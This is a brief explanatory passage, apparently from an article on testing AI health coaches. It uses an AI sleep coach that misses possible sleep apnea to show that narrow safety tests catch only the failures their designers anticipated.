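But a test can reveal only the problems its designers thought to include. Suppose a user sleeps eight hours, snores loudly and wakes up exhausted, and the coach recommends an earlier bedtime. He may have sleep apnea, a breathing disorder that an earlier bedtime won't cure. A test that checks only whether the coach names a disease, claims a license or changes a dose would miss this mistake, and the user may thank the coach for the advice.
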